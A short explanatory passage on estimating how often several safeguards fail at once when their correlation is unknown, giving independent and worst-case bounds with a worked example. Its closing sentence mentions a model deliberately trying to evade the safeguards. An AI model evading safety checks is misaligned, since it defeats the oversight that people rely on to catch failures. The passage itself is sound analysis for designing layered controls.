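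An analyst can report a range for how often several safeguards all fail together without knowing how correlated their failures are. Suppose three safeguards fail 1%, 5% and 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.005% of the time. They can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so the maximum is 1%. If the failures are positively correlated, the true rate is between these two figures, which differ by a factor of 200. Narrowing the range requires evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons. The range holds only if the three failure rates apply to the situation in question, and a model trying to evade the safeguards could raise all of them.
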